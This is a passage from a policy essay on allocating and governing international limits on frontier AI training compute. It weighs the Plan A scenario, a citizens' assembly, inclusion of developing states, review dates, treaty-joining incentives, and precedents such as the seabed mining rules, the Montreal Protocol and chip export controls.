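The critic's main evidence is an episode set in 2031. A Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after release. Chinese regulators think this is safe, but American regulators want a ban. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain and shout at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban in both countries. The resulting general rule is that the Consortium bans whatever "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" considers unsafe.

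According to the critic, states sign agreements precisely to get something better than the balance of power would give them. The World Trade Organization's dispute procedure, for example, is supposed to make such outcomes possible. Here the lack of a procedure would be frightening as well as unfair, because two governments, each able to cripple the other's economy, would have no agreed way to settle a quarrel without using that power. The critic also doubts that the omission is accidental, since a procedure that suited the United States would tend not to suit China, and neither would want third countries to hold the tie-breaking vote.

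One of the scenario's authors replied in the comments that the group had debated how much structure to impose and still thought it had chosen well. The author invited anyone with a better design than realpolitik to propose it, and argued that even a "relatively structureless" deal, in which research is public and governments muddle through case by case, would be a significant improvement on what exists now. The critic answered that the lack of structure would itself stop governments from signing. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar shows clearly whether someone has launched a missile, whereas the alarm in this case would come from experts who often disagree.

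The author's reply is reasonable if the deal is compared with no deal at all. But Buchanan and Keohane's third condition also asks for a comparison with feasible alternatives, and one of those is the same deal with a modest procedure. Two governments that could agree to inspect each other's data centres could probably also agree to refer disputes to a panel for thirty days before either made any threats. The panel could be useful without binding powers, because it would have to give reasons that other countries could read.

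Consent is also weak. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed some of the writing, says the remaining countries join as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" and follow the rules in exchange for data centres, access to AI and a share of future wealth. He calls this a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary, because no other country could do much with AI on its own. He may be right that these countries lack the power to obstruct the deal, but the reason it gives Brazilians to obey is the benefits they would receive, rather than a vote on the rules.

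The scenario does much better on information. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* points out that the evidence would be open to academics, independent researchers and the public instead of staying inside the laboratories. Any licensing body would find it hard to match that openness. But accountability also requires somebody who can act on the information. If a Brazilian scientist proved from public data that the Consortium had approved something dangerous, Brazil would have no formal way to challenge the decision.

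The same openness could threaten privacy, which bears on the human rights condition. The critic pointed out that inspectors' equipment could let governments read nearly everything people typed into an AI system. The author replied that most other plans were worse for privacy, except Plan S, a nearly complete pause in AI development, and that the deal would still work if far more of the computing were private. A third commenter doubted that any such promise would last, because those carrying out a plan that limits their power would prefer a nearly identical plan without the limits. The author accepted that advanced AI tends to concentrate power but thought that a group of governments, some of them democracies, would still be much less bad than a single dictator. This is a good argument for having several governments in charge, and it would be stronger if more than one of the democracies had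 a real vote.

### An assembly drawn by lot

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) look for a source of authority outside governments and companies. Hélène Landemore is a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs. They start from 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours. The race went on anyway, because each company feared the others and Washington and Beijing feared each other.

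Landemore and Tang compare this to a stag hunt, a game named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he doubts the others. For example, if a share of the stag is worth 4 and a hare is worth 3, a hunter should stay if he thinks there is more than a 75% chance that everyone else will. Players in this position need assurance that the others will cooperate more than they need a ruler to force them.

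They argue that assurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides find credible. Evaluators who work for the companies and judge them by thresholds the companies chose cannot reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly as the witness, one that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both laboratories and governments.

Landemore and Tang's argument depends on how much a government values racing while its rival waits. If a government thought it could do this safely and that the lead was worth 5, it would race even if it was certain of its rival's restraint, and no witness would change its mind. Landemore and Tang think a temporary lead that might ruin everyone is worth less than a shared slowdown. Someone who expects AI to be dangerous will probably agree, but the officials who decide whether to race may not.

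A world assembly would also be small compared with the public it represented. In 2021 the organisers of a Global Assembly on climate change chose 100 people by lot and presented their declaration at the UN conference in Glasgow, where negotiators were free to ignore it. If everyone had the same chance of selection, an assembly of 100 would have about seventeen Indians, and about half of all draws would include no Kenyans. Members from authoritarian countries would have to go home afterwards, which might affect what they said. Voters could not remove anyone, and whoever chose the experts and wrote the questions would have a lot of influence.

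Even so, an assembly could help to decide how much risk is acceptable, a question that technical expertise cannot settle. Governments with frontier companies have an interest in accepting more risk. A few hundred people who had heard the evidence and had no stake in a licence would be a better source of advice. An assembly could also represent Saudi or Chinese people directly, though only if their governments let them take part freely. It would be much less suited to choosing between two applicants for a licence, because that requires access to technical secrets, speed and someone who has to answer for mistakes.

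### States without a frontier developer

The more familiar way to broaden participation is to give votes to states that have no frontier developer. Sumaya Nur Adan set out the considerations on both sides in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, before the first global AI summit in 2023. In favor of a small group, Adan explains that small groups agree faster and that only a few countries can create most of the danger. Rules that start in a small group can also spread, as when more than 130 countries joined a global minimum tax that began as a discussion among mostly rich ones.

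Adan still thinks the case for early inclusion is stronger than policymakers assume. Capabilities spread as development gets cheaper, so a regime will eventually need the cooperation of countries that don't matter to it today. A single country can already undo the other countries' work, for instance by failing to stop the publication of a tool for designing biological weapons, which may take little compute to build. Frontier companies' products also affect countries that have no such companies.

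Her evidence includes two failed agreements, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, which a few major economies led and others distrusted. These are weaker precedents than they look, because opposition inside rich democracies did much to defeat them. France pulled out of the first in 1998, and the European Parliament voted down the second in 2012. They do illustrate that an agreement can lose its legitimacy at home as well as abroad when a few governments negotiate it largely in private.

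Her warning that excluded countries would turn to a rival coalition has held up better. In July 2026 twenty-nine countries, including Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement in Shanghai to create a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to *Why China's AI vision is winning the Global South* (2026), published by the Chinese state outlet China.org.cn. That month Xi Jinping warned of a "new historical injustice" in AI, a phrase that analysts trace to China's memory of falling behind in earlier technological revolutions (CNA, *Xi Jinping warns of ‘new historical injustice’ in AI*, 2026). In August a draft American letter to dozens of countries, seen by Reuters, stated that joining China's framework would exclude them from the American one, according to *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), published in another Chinese state newspaper. A licensing body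 that only one of these camps recognised would lack sociological legitimacy across much of the world, however well it behaved.

A licensing body could include every government without having all 193 vote on each training run. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a general conference of all its members and a 35-member board that does most of the governing. Similarly, every member of a licensing body could vote on the level of the cap, the pass mark and the formula for shares, while a smaller council decided individual applications. Kenya would then have a vote on the general rules, and the leading states would keep the secrecy and speed that inspections need.

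### Why the review needs a date

Shares based on the current ranking of states may soon be out of date. The critic of Plan A estimates the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months, isn't sure whether it will grow or shrink, and notes that China is ahead in electricity, batteries and industrial robots. The author who replied agreed that China might catch up, and said that the side falling behind usually has more reason to want a deal. So a government that insists on permanent shares while it leads may ask for new terms a few years later.

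Technical change would upset the shares even if the ranking held. At the rate of improvement in training that Scher and colleagues cite, a fixed quota would allow as much training after five years as a quota 243 times as large would have allowed at the start. Arms agreements have not always lasted five years. Alexander mentions the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which was in operation for barely two years.

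A promise to review the shares when circumstances require it is not enough, because the states that benefit can always say that circumstances do not require it yet. A fixed review date removes that excuse. Setting the date before anyone knows who will lead in 2036 also helps, because each government then has some reason to want terms it could accept whether it leads or not. Once the order has changed, both the new leader and the old one will know what they stand to lose.

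The rule for what happens if the review fails matters at least as much. The IMF has to review its quotas at least every five years, but if its members cannot agree, the old quotas continue, so those who like them can wait. If all development rights and the cap itself lapsed on the review date instead, waiting would be risky for everyone, but a failed meeting would restart the race. It would be safer to keep the cap in force until members changed it and let only the shares expire. If talks failed, the shares could move each year by a tenth of the original gap towards a formula that everyone had accepted at the start. If that formula were population, the American share would fall from 72% to about 65% in the first year, which is enough to bring the United States back to negotiations without ruining its companies.

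Reviews can also be too frequent. If national shares are reviewed every year and existing capability affects them, states will keep buying chips to improve their position. The body could review technical thresholds every year, as Miotti and Wasil proposed, and national shares perhaps every five years, using data from before the review was announced. Intelsat's European founders got better terms through an agreed renegotiation, whereas the non-nuclear states gave up their chance to set an end date for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty when they extended it indefinitely.

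## Which allocations states would join

A review date can only help states that have joined, and no government has to join. The economist Scott Barrett (1994) builds a theory of treaties on this fact in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*. He starts from the point that no third party can enforce an agreement between states as a court enforces a contract. A treaty therefore lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that no member would do better by leaving.

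### Why large treaties tend to be weak

A simplified model of 193 identical countries illustrates the difficulty. A country that holds back from frontier training loses 2.5 units and makes every country, itself included, safer by an amount worth 1 unit. If all of them held back, each would come out 190.5 units ahead.

But a country that held back alone would lose 2.5 and gain 1, and two countries that held back would each lose 2.5 and gain 2. Three would each lose 2.5 and gain 3, so a treaty of three is worth having. If one of them left, the other two would stop holding back as well, and the one that left would lose its net gain of 0.5. A member of a treaty of four could leave, save 2.5 and give up only 1, because the remaining three would keep holding back. Larger treaties would shrink in the same way until three members were left, and the other 190 countries would get a benefit of 3 without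 holding back.

Differences between real countries help here. The United States and China hold most of the world's compute, so restraint by those two would produce most of the safety. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, also points out that cooperation is often easier in small groups of countries that deal with one another, because each can respond in kind to bad behaviour.

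In the same article he argues that negotiating shares is much easier than getting every state to join a treaty and comply with it. If cooperation leaves the group better off as a whole, some combination of shares and payments will leave every member better off. He thinks the negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, were wrong to concentrate on targets and timetables.

*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argues that a treaty must attract members, make them comply and require something substantial of them, and that Kyoto did none of these. Developing countries joined because the treaty did not require them to cut emissions. Russia joined because its emissions allowance was larger than it needed. It was allowed to emit as much as it had in 1990, but by 2005 it was emitting almost 29% less. The United States stayed out. Canada joined, but its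 emissions were about 30% above its target in 2005.

The Kyoto Protocol attracted Russia with an emissions quota larger than it would use. A licensing body for frontier AI could attract states the same way, but it would then have to give other members smaller quotas or raise the cap.

### A test for joining

A simple test captures most of what a government would consider:

*share + other benefits + gain in safety ≥ outside option*

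The outside option is what the state can expect if it stays out of the treaty. The gain in safety is how much safer the state would be with the treaty than in the world it expects if it refuses to join. Measuring everything in units of compute makes the two comparable, as in the example of five states and a cap of 100 units.

Suppose A's outside option is worth 75 units, equal to its share of the world's present compute, and it values the gain in safety at 30. To join, it then needs 45 units or the equivalent. Equal shares would give it only 20, so A would stay out. Other benefits could make up the missing 25 units, which would cost $12.5 billion a year at the earlier price of $500 million a unit. But A has an income of $80,000 per head, and the countries paying it to sign would include C and E, whose incomes per head are $3,000 and $2,000.

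Suppose the other states' outside options also match their present compute. How much safety a state gains by joining depends on whether the treaty would survive without it. The treaty would probably collapse without B, so B also gains 30 by joining. It could survive without C, D or E, so each of them would be about as safe outside it as inside.

| State | Outside option | Gain in safety from joining | Units it needs |
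|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 30 | 45 |
| B | 15 | 30 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the five rules, only allocation by existing capability would lead all five states to join. A would refuse to join under any of the other four, D would also refuse under the need rule, and C would also refuse under an equal split among certified states. But the capability rule gives A 75 units when it would join for 45. The smallest shares the five states would accept add up to 55 units, so negotiators could give every state enough to join and divide the remaining 45 by population, need or any other principle.

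These are minimums, and governments would bargain for more. B would accept no units if it had no other choice, but it could block the treaty by refusing to join, so it could hold out for a large part of the remainder. It might also care more about the gap between itself and A than about its own total. A would have reason to exaggerate its outside option, which other governments cannot observe directly. Since a frontier run takes 25 units, A might also insist on 50 so that it could do two.

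The result also depends heavily on how dangerous A thinks frontier AI is. If A valued the gain in safety at 55, an equal share of 20 units would be enough for it to join. If A saw no danger, it would need all 75 units.

Trust matters in the same way. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that, as in the stag hunt, a government has reason to hold back only if it is fairly sure that its rival will too. If A thought that B was as likely to cheat as not, and that cheating would make the treaty worthless, A would value the gain in safety at 15 instead of 30 and would need 60 units. Good inspections would reduce this doubt, so negotiators could offer A less and leave more for everyone else.

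Wagman, who once chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the amount of AI research that AI does by itself, and on which kinds of development would slow or pause when those signs appeared. They would not negotiate a permanent speed limit. This would make joining easier, because nobody would give up anything until the signs appeared. It would also postpone the decision on shares until the governments had the least time to make it.

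### States with nothing to withhold

An allocation that gives E nothing still passes the test for E, since E has no compute and its refusal would not endanger anyone. That changes if E can host or supply a rival project. Suppose a company that lost its licence in A offered E $5 billion a year to let it build a data centre there. E's outside option would rise to 10 units, and the treaty would have to match it. Countries without a frontier developer but with cheap electricity, such as some Gulf states, could expect offers like this. The Netherlands also has leverage, because its chipmaking machines could equip a rival project.

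A treaty designed only to attract members would therefore reward states for the trouble they could cause and give the least powerful states the least. In *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Cai and Guan (2026) argue that it is easy to collect developing countries' signatures, but that real inclusion means enabling those countries to evaluate models, regulate purchases, build datasets and use computing power. They also doubt that developing countries will soon act as one bloc, because India and Brazil have far more room to manoeuvre than Fiji. Fiji would have to rely on other states' sense of fairness for a share that India could probably bargain for.

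### A fair share that the miners refused

Negotiators have tried to give poorer states a share in a resource that only rich ones could exploit. Lumps of rock on parts of the deep seabed contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention declared the seabed beyond national jurisdiction "the common heritage of mankind" and set up an International Seabed Authority to license mining there.

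The terms strongly favoured countries that could not mine. An applicant had to identify enough seabed for two mines of equal estimated value, and the authority kept one of the sites for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. If the Enterprise could not buy the technology it needed on the open market, licence holders had to sell it their own on fair commercial terms. Member states had to lend or guarantee the money for the Enterprise's first mine. The convention also limited production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land. Fifteen years after commercial mining began, a conference could start to revise the system, and a three-quarters majority could eventually bind the states that disagreed.

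In April 1982, 130 states voted for the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and four voted against, including the United States. Seventeen abstained, among them Britain and West Germany. President Reagan refused to sign because of the convention's rules on seabed mining. The industrial countries lost little by staying out, since most governments already accepted much of the rest of the convention, such as the rules on navigation, as customary law. Several of them passed their own mining laws, and in 1984 eight agreed not to license overlapping sites.

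By late 1993 sixty states had ratified the convention, enough to bring it into force a year later, but nearly all of them were developing countries. The authority would have had few members that could pay for it and hardly any with a company able to mine. In July 1994 the UN General Assembly therefore voted 121 to none, with seven abstentions, to adopt an agreement that rewrote the mining rules.

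The new agreement removed the compulsory sale of technology, the limits on production, the duty to finance the Enterprise and a yearly charge of $1 million on each licence holder. It also let small groups of members block decisions in the authority's council, including a group of the states that had invested most in seabed mining. Germany joined the convention that year, Japan and France in 1996 and Britain in 1997. It now has about 170 parties.

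The developing countries still kept the common heritage principle and the reserved sites, which give countries that cannot mine now a chance to do so later. The industrial countries had objected mainly to paying for their competitors and to rules that others could change without them. A compute treaty could similarly reserve quotas for countries that are not ready to use them, but it would probably lose the leading states if it also required them to finance and equip the newcomers.

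The case is weaker evidence about AI because metal prices had fallen by 1994 and nobody had started commercial mining, so developing countries were giving up shares in an industry that did not exist. For the same reason, the twelve-year delay did little damage, whereas a cap on frontier AI would be pointless if the United States ignored it for twelve years. The United States did not join even on the new terms. It signed the 1994 agreement but has never ratified it, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining licences under a 1980 American law rather than through the authority.

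### How the ozone treaty won everyone

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. Twenty-four countries and the European Community initially signed it, and by 2009 every UN member had ratified it.

The Montreal Protocol initially allocated CFC use by grandfathering. Each industrial country had to freeze its use at the 1986 level and then halve it, so those that had used the most could go on using the most for a while. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year, compared with more than a kilogram in the United States, received a ten-year grace period during which their use could grow to 0.3 kilograms.

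China and India refused these terms. Both expected their number of refrigerators to rise rapidly, and neither wanted to pay extra for substitutes when rich countries had caused nearly all the damage. In 1990 members created a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. It would have $160 million for the first three years, or $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Donors and recipients hold equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund, and any vote needs a majority of each group to pass.

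The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Members stopped buying CFCs from them, and later stopped selling them CFCs or buying their products that contained CFCs. Taiwan could not join, but it followed the rules to avoid the restrictions.

Barrett (2000) explains that trade restrictions on outsiders change the decision about joining, because once enough countries are members, each remaining country prefers to join. He thinks that payments alone achieve little, and that the fund mainly replaced the problem of making rich countries cut their own emissions with the problem of making them pay for poor countries' cuts.

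Grandfathering was easier to accept because it was temporary. Members tightened the limits until industrial countries had almost stopped using CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, so the unequal shares all fell to nearly zero. Members allowed a few exceptions for uses they judged essential, such as asthma inhalers, but each country had to ask the others for these and could not claim them on the basis of past use.

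A compute treaty would not have the ozone treaty's biggest advantage, which was that the most important state stood to gain from joining without any share or payment. In 1988 the American government estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion up to 2075 and bring it benefits worth about $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had cut CFCs, the United States would have gained about $1.4 trillion by doing so. Substitutes for CFCs were also becoming available, whereas frontier AI has no obvious substitute.

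### What voters and negotiators call fair

Governments also have to defend a treaty at home. In *Mass Support for Global Climate Agreements Depends on Institutional Design*, Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve (2013) tested which features of a climate treaty win public support. They showed pairs of imaginary treaties to 8,500 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States and asked which treaty in each pair they preferred. They varied the features at random to isolate the effect of each. For instance, the cost to an average American household ranged from $53 to $267 a month, and the number of member countries was 20, 80 or 160.

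People in four rich countries preferred cheaper treaties with more members, and they preferred a small penalty for countries that missed their targets to no penalty. The least popular way to divide the costs was for rich countries to pay everything, as one might expect given where the respondents lived. Preferences were similar in all four countries.

If opinion about AI works the same way, a wider treaty would be easier for an American president to defend even if the added members had no compute, so countries like E would have some value as members. But the experiment measured reactions to hypothetical costs, and voters might be much less patient if their own retirement savings depended on AI companies.

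Polls suggest that the British and American publics would accept limits on AI. In a YouGov poll of January 2025, 60% of British adults supported a ban on developing AI smarter than humans. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published that October, 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe, or should never be developed. The institute campaigns for such limits, so its survey calls for some caution. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, also considers public support plausible in these two countries, but notes that data are sparse in most others. Neither poll asked who should get a licence if governments allowed exceptions, so they don't show whether people would accept a limit that stopped their own country's companies and let a rival's continue.

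Negotiators are likely to describe whatever suits them as fair. *On the Self-Interested Use of Equity in International Climate Negotiations* (Lange et al., 2010) surveyed people involved in climate policy around the world about how strongly the main groups of countries supported various principles, such as equal emissions per head or making polluters pay. It compared the answers with estimates of what each principle would cost those countries. Respondents generally saw countries as supporting the principles that would cost them least. These are the perceptions of informed observers, who may be too cynical about negotiators.

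*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Linda Babcock and colleagues, 1995) suggests that the bias can be sincere. In its experiment, pairs of students negotiated a settlement in a lawsuit over a road accident. All of them read the same evidence, and they had to pay legal costs if they failed to agree. When the students learned which side they were on before reading the evidence, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. The students who knew their side beforehand seem to have read the evidence in its favour without noticing.

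American and Chinese negotiators already know whether their country is ahead or behind, so each side might sincerely believe that its preferred measure of capability is the neutral one. They cannot be sure which country will be ahead later, so it should be easier to agree now on how to divide future increases in the cap than on how to divide today's cap.

### Chips as the price of staying out

Trade restrictions helped make the ozone treaty universal, and the obvious counterpart for AI is restricting trade in chips. Haydn Belfield, of the University of Cambridge, proposes this in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that followed an international agency's safeguards. A state that failed an inspection would lose access until it complied. He bases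 the proposal on an article of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that limits exports of nuclear material to places under international safeguards.

The plan would start with a registry of who owned each advanced chip, based on reports from as few as six companies. Random audits would follow, and then new chips would carry hardware that could confirm their location. Remote enforcement is also possible, using chips that slow down or stop unless they regularly receive a signed approval. Members would begin refusing to supply states outside the agreement only after these steps.

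Belfield thinks chips suit this purpose better than uranium does. Each of the nuclear goods that exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers, but many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, all in the United States or allied countries. Stockpiled chips also soon become uncompetitive as newer ones are released, so the disadvantage of staying out would grow every year.

The agreement would lower outside options. If D imported all its chips and the sellers cut it off, its outside option might fall from 8 units to 2 within a few years, and it would join for much less. Cutting off chips is a very effective inducement, but it also lets a treaty's drafters offer other countries worse terms. Belfield accepts that people may criticise the agreement, like the nuclear treaty, for dividing states into those allowed to have a dangerous capability and those that are not.

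The threat also has to be believable. Barrett's 2008 article gives an example from trade. The United States put tariffs on imported steel in 2002, and the World Trade Organization allowed the European Union to retaliate. The EU chose targets such as citrus fruit from Florida, a state that mattered in the coming presidential election, and President Bush removed the tariffs before the retaliation began. Carrying out the threat was in the EU's interest. Chip sellers would lose revenue by cutting off a customer, but they could probably sell the chips elsewhere as long as demand exceeded supply.

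This inducement would be much harder to use on the two states that matter most. A threat against the United States would require Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan to withhold chips or chipmaking machines from the country they rely on for protection. China already faces most of the penalty without having refused any treaty. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that Nvidia's H200, its second-tier AI chip, was still the best that China could buy under licence. The article also reports that the Commerce Department had just tightened the rules on renting chips abroad.

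With China, then, access to chips would have to be a reward for joining. Bessent also said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own supply. If China succeeds, the offer of chips will lose much of its value, so Washington has more bargaining power now than it may have in a few years.

### Leaving

A member applies the joining test again whenever circumstances change, so governments will want to know before joining how they can leave. Finke surveyed earlier treaties on arms and the environment and found that none set conditions for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose. Most do, though, let a single state withdraw.

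Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have capped the compute used in training, and that a few much less capable states have stayed out. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. These conditions would have to address uncontrolled AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the members could not agree on them by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it expire. A member could leave earlier, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it.

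The four-month notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to match the leaders and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members that began to withdraw as soon as they noticed could still stay ahead. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, since only about 28% of the 86 agreements in a study Finke cites had shorter notice periods.

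A short notice period for withdrawal suits members worried about an outsider but is a problem if the leader leaves. At the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about twelve days, and the United States could start one without building anything. Four months would give China time to restart its own projects, but countries without data centres could do very little. A rule requiring longer notice from the members with the most compute would be fairer to the others, but the members it applied to would be the least likely to accept it.

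Finke would omit the exit clause if no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI, partly because of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. That treaty limited total battleship tonnage to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No state could end it before the close of 1936, and a state that wanted to end it had to give two years' notice.

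The naval treaty slowed an expensive arms race for more than a decade, but its unequal shares helped bring the treaty to an end. Many Japanese officers resented a limit that was 60% of the American one. In 1934 Japan demanded equality, failed to get it and gave notice that it would leave. A better ratio might not have kept Japan in, because by then it had become a much stronger naval power and had invaded Manchuria. Still, a state that has outgrown its share will compare that share with what it could now build.

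### Where governments stand

The American government currently rejects the idea of a global limit. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, dismissed attempts to create a global framework for AI and offered partnerships between free-market economies instead (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). On 19 November, at a summit in Shenzhen, President Trump called AI "almost completely good" and said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News, *US opposes globalist regulation of AI*, 2026). A government that sees so little danger sees little safety to gain from joining. No allocation would attract it, because even if its share equalled everything it has now, joining would only add inspections. For now, disagreement about the danger is a bigger obstacle to a limit than disagreement about shares.

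China is more open to international rules. It does not oppose international oversight within the United Nations, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), and at the Shenzhen talks Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control. This may be sincere, but it is also what the test would predict of a country in B's position, because a limit on frontier development would restrain its stronger rival more.

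The United States and China have agreed to measures that do not require either to give up compute. After a summit in Washington in September, they announced a channel for handling AI incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). They planned to use a November meeting in Shenzhen to share methods of testing models and set up a direct line for alerts about serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). Bessent then announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action that uses AI, but added that American laboratories still needed to keep their lead.

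The UN has been building institutions that advise, discuss and raise money. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva in July, where an independent scientific panel released a preliminary report and Secretary-General Guterres announced a Global Fund for AI and a network to help countries build skills. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, think that much now depends on who succeeds Guterres, who is stepping down after ten years. None of these bodies can cap development or issue a licence. A majority in the General Assembly could propose a cap with generous shares for developing countries, but the states with the technology can ignore such a majority for a long time, as happened with the seabed rules.
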